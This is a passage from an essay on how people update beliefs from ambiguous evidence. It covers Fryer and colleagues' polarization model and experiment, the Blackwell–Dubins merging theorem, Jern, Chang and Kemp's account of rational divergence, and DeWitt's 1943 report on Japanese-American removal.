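If clear items are right 90 per cent of the time, this limit is about 44 per cent. A lucky early run of clear items may still correct a mistaken view. But Fryer and colleagues prove that, above the limit, two people who start on opposite sides may each approach complete certainty that their own side is right, and that this becomes almost inevitable as the share of unclear items nears 100 per cent.

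People might adopt such a habit because they often have to act at once. A sentry who sees a fire must decide whether to raise the alarm, and his best guess is whatever he already thinks more likely. Fryer and colleagues show that this rule is close to optimal for someone who remembers only past guesses and cares mainly about the next few decisions. Someone with the same poor memory who cares about the long run does better to interpret unclear evidence by tossing a coin for a time, and to follow belief only later. Tossing a coin leads to more wrong guesses at first, but it doesn't favour either side.

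### What 608 readers did

Fryer and colleagues also tested the idea on 608 people recruited online. The participants read six summaries of real studies on climate change and six on the death penalty. They rated what each summary showed on a scale from −8 to 8, and gave their own opinion before and after. People at opposite ends of the opinion scale typically rated the same summary only about one or two points apart. The bias was modest, as one might expect from the death-penalty experiments described earlier.

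The evidence for polarization is weaker. More than half the participants moved further from the average opinion on at least one of the two topics, but only about 33 per cent did so on any given topic. If moves on the two topics were independent, 55 per cent of participants would move further away on at least one, which is almost exactly what happened. Some of these moves may also be noise, because people who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers, and no comparison group answered twice without reading the summaries. Overall, opinions spread out somewhat on climate change, but not detectably on the death penalty.

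The model predicts a bias in how people read evidence on both sides, but participants seemed to exaggerate evidence that agreed with them and read opposing evidence fairly accurately. The samples may have been too small to tell whether this result contradicts the model.

Fryer and colleagues also concede that "no experiment can really reject Bayesian updating". Someone with complicated enough background beliefs could correctly reach any of the answers the participants gave. Popper would have recognised the difficulty, because the claim that people follow Bayes' rule excludes no result until someone specifies what else they believe.

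### When shared evidence must bring people together

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that people with different priors will come to agree under certain conditions. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the theorem as showing that all rational and "not too opinionated" people will agree, given enough common data.

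In the theorem, "not too opinionated" means that each person gives some probability, however small, to any course of events to which the other gives some. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* calls this condition absolute continuity. Suppose one gambler is certain that a coin lands heads 50 per cent of the time, and another is certain that it does so 60 per cent of the time. No number of tosses will make them agree, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If each gives the other's view even a 1 per cent chance, and one of them is right, their forecasts will almost certainly merge.

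The theorem also requires both people to update by Bayes' rule on the same unending stream of data. Ann and Ben see the same items, but after the first unclear one they no longer remember the same items. They therefore do not meet this condition, and their drift to opposite certainties does not contradict the theorem.

The theorem applies only to forecasts of future observations. If two theories predict the same observations, people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about which theory is true. For example, Einstein's and Whitehead's theories of gravity predict the same deflection of starlight, so photographing more eclipses could never have decided between them.

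The theorem also sets no time limit. Suppose A is true, one person starts at 1,000 to 1 for A, another starts at 1,000 to 1 for B, and clear items are again worth 2 to 1. On average, the second person needs about 30 clear items to reach even odds and another 30 to reach 1,000 to 1 for A. If only one item in ten is clear, he needs about 600 items in all, and a dispute about a single event may never produce that many.

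### When correct reasoners move apart

Two people who both follow Bayes' rule may change their beliefs in opposite directions on the same evidence before they agree. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two people glance at the board and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player. The other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. Neither has reasoned badly, and they could settle the matter by asking who has which colour.

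Jern and colleagues worked out when this can happen, assuming that the two people agree on how the evidence depends on everything else and differ only in their priors. If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, both must move in the same direction. They can move apart only if another factor, like the players' colours, affects the evidence other than through the hypothesis. When Jern and colleagues chose the probabilities at random for arrangements of this kind, between 5 and 12 per cent of the trials produced divergence. Divergence is therefore fairly uncommon, but it does not require highly unusual probabilities.

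They applied this to the students studied by Lord and colleagues. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the death penalty deters murder, but only a 20 per cent chance that most experts agree. She also thinks that studies are usually right when the experts are right, and no better than a coin toss when the experts are wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. Bob's views are the reverse of hers. Each reads one study that supports the claim and one that opposes it.

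If the experts are right, a study gives the correct answer 90 per cent of the time, so the chance that one particular study is right and the other wrong is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If the experts are wrong, that chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Mixed results are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts reject deterrence, so her confidence that the death penalty deters rises from 80 to 88 per cent. Bob's falls from 20 to 12 per cent.

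Alice still obeys the rule that DeWitt broke. Before reading anything, she could have listed the possible outcomes:

| The two studies | Chance, on Alice's beliefs | Her belief in deterrence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both find deterrence | 30% | 96% |
| One finds it and one does not | 40% | 88% |
| Neither finds it | 30% | 54% |

The average is 80 per cent, which is where she started. Mixed evidence makes her more confident only because two unfavourable studies would have made her much less so. If somebody claims good reasons for becoming more confident after unclear evidence, it is fair to ask which result would have made them less confident.

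Jern and colleagues claim only that the Stanford students may have thought like this, since the experiment cannot rule it out. This defence of the students is reasonable but limited, because nobody asked them what they believed about experts, and a theorist who chooses background beliefs after seeing the result can make almost any change of mind look correct. Jern and colleagues also ran a new experiment, in which people tended to change their beliefs in the directions the calculation predicts. This supports the theory better than fitting it to old results does.

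### Writing down "unclear"

Ann and Ben could avoid their false certainty by recording each unclear item as unclear. They could still guess what it meant when they had to act on it, but they would write the guess in a separate column and count only the description when they later assessed the evidence.

This would leave them where they began, at 60:40 in opposite directions, but each would know that the evidence had given them no new reason to think the other was wrong. It would also let them correct the record. If the log says "fire near Seattle, cause unknown", somebody can add "farmer burning brush" a week later, but nobody is likely to check an entry that says "enemy signal".

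Many real items are not perfectly balanced, and throwing them all away would waste information. Even weak evidence can lead people who disagree to favour the same explanation, if they record how weak it is. Suppose that each of the twelve items slightly favoured A, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Together they would favour A by about 3 to 1. Ann would move to 4.7 to 1 for A and Ben to about 2 to 1, so both would now favour A.

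DeWitt's own account of the removal shows how a record can go wrong without such notes. The *Final Report* he sent to the War Department in 1943 cited weapons that the FBI had found in Japanese homes and businesses, as well as alleged signals from the shore to Japanese submarines. The Federal Communications Commission investigated the signals and found nothing to support the claim. The FBI had seized 2,592 guns and 1,652 sticks of dynamite by May 1942, but one truckload of guns and ammunition came from a sporting goods shop, and the Justice Department found no evidence that anyone meant to use the dynamite in bombs. Edward Ennis, a lawyer at the department, complained of the report's "numerous false statements" and advised the government not to cite it as justification for the removal.

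Keeping such a record is hard because somebody has to decide which items are unclear. A person who is sure of a plot may sincerely regard a light on the shore as a clear signal. It helps if the person who classifies the reports does not know which side each one is supposed to support, or at least has different expectations. The communications commission had no particular reason to expect spies, and when one of its officials in California checked the files, he found no active case of an enemy alien with a radio transmitter.
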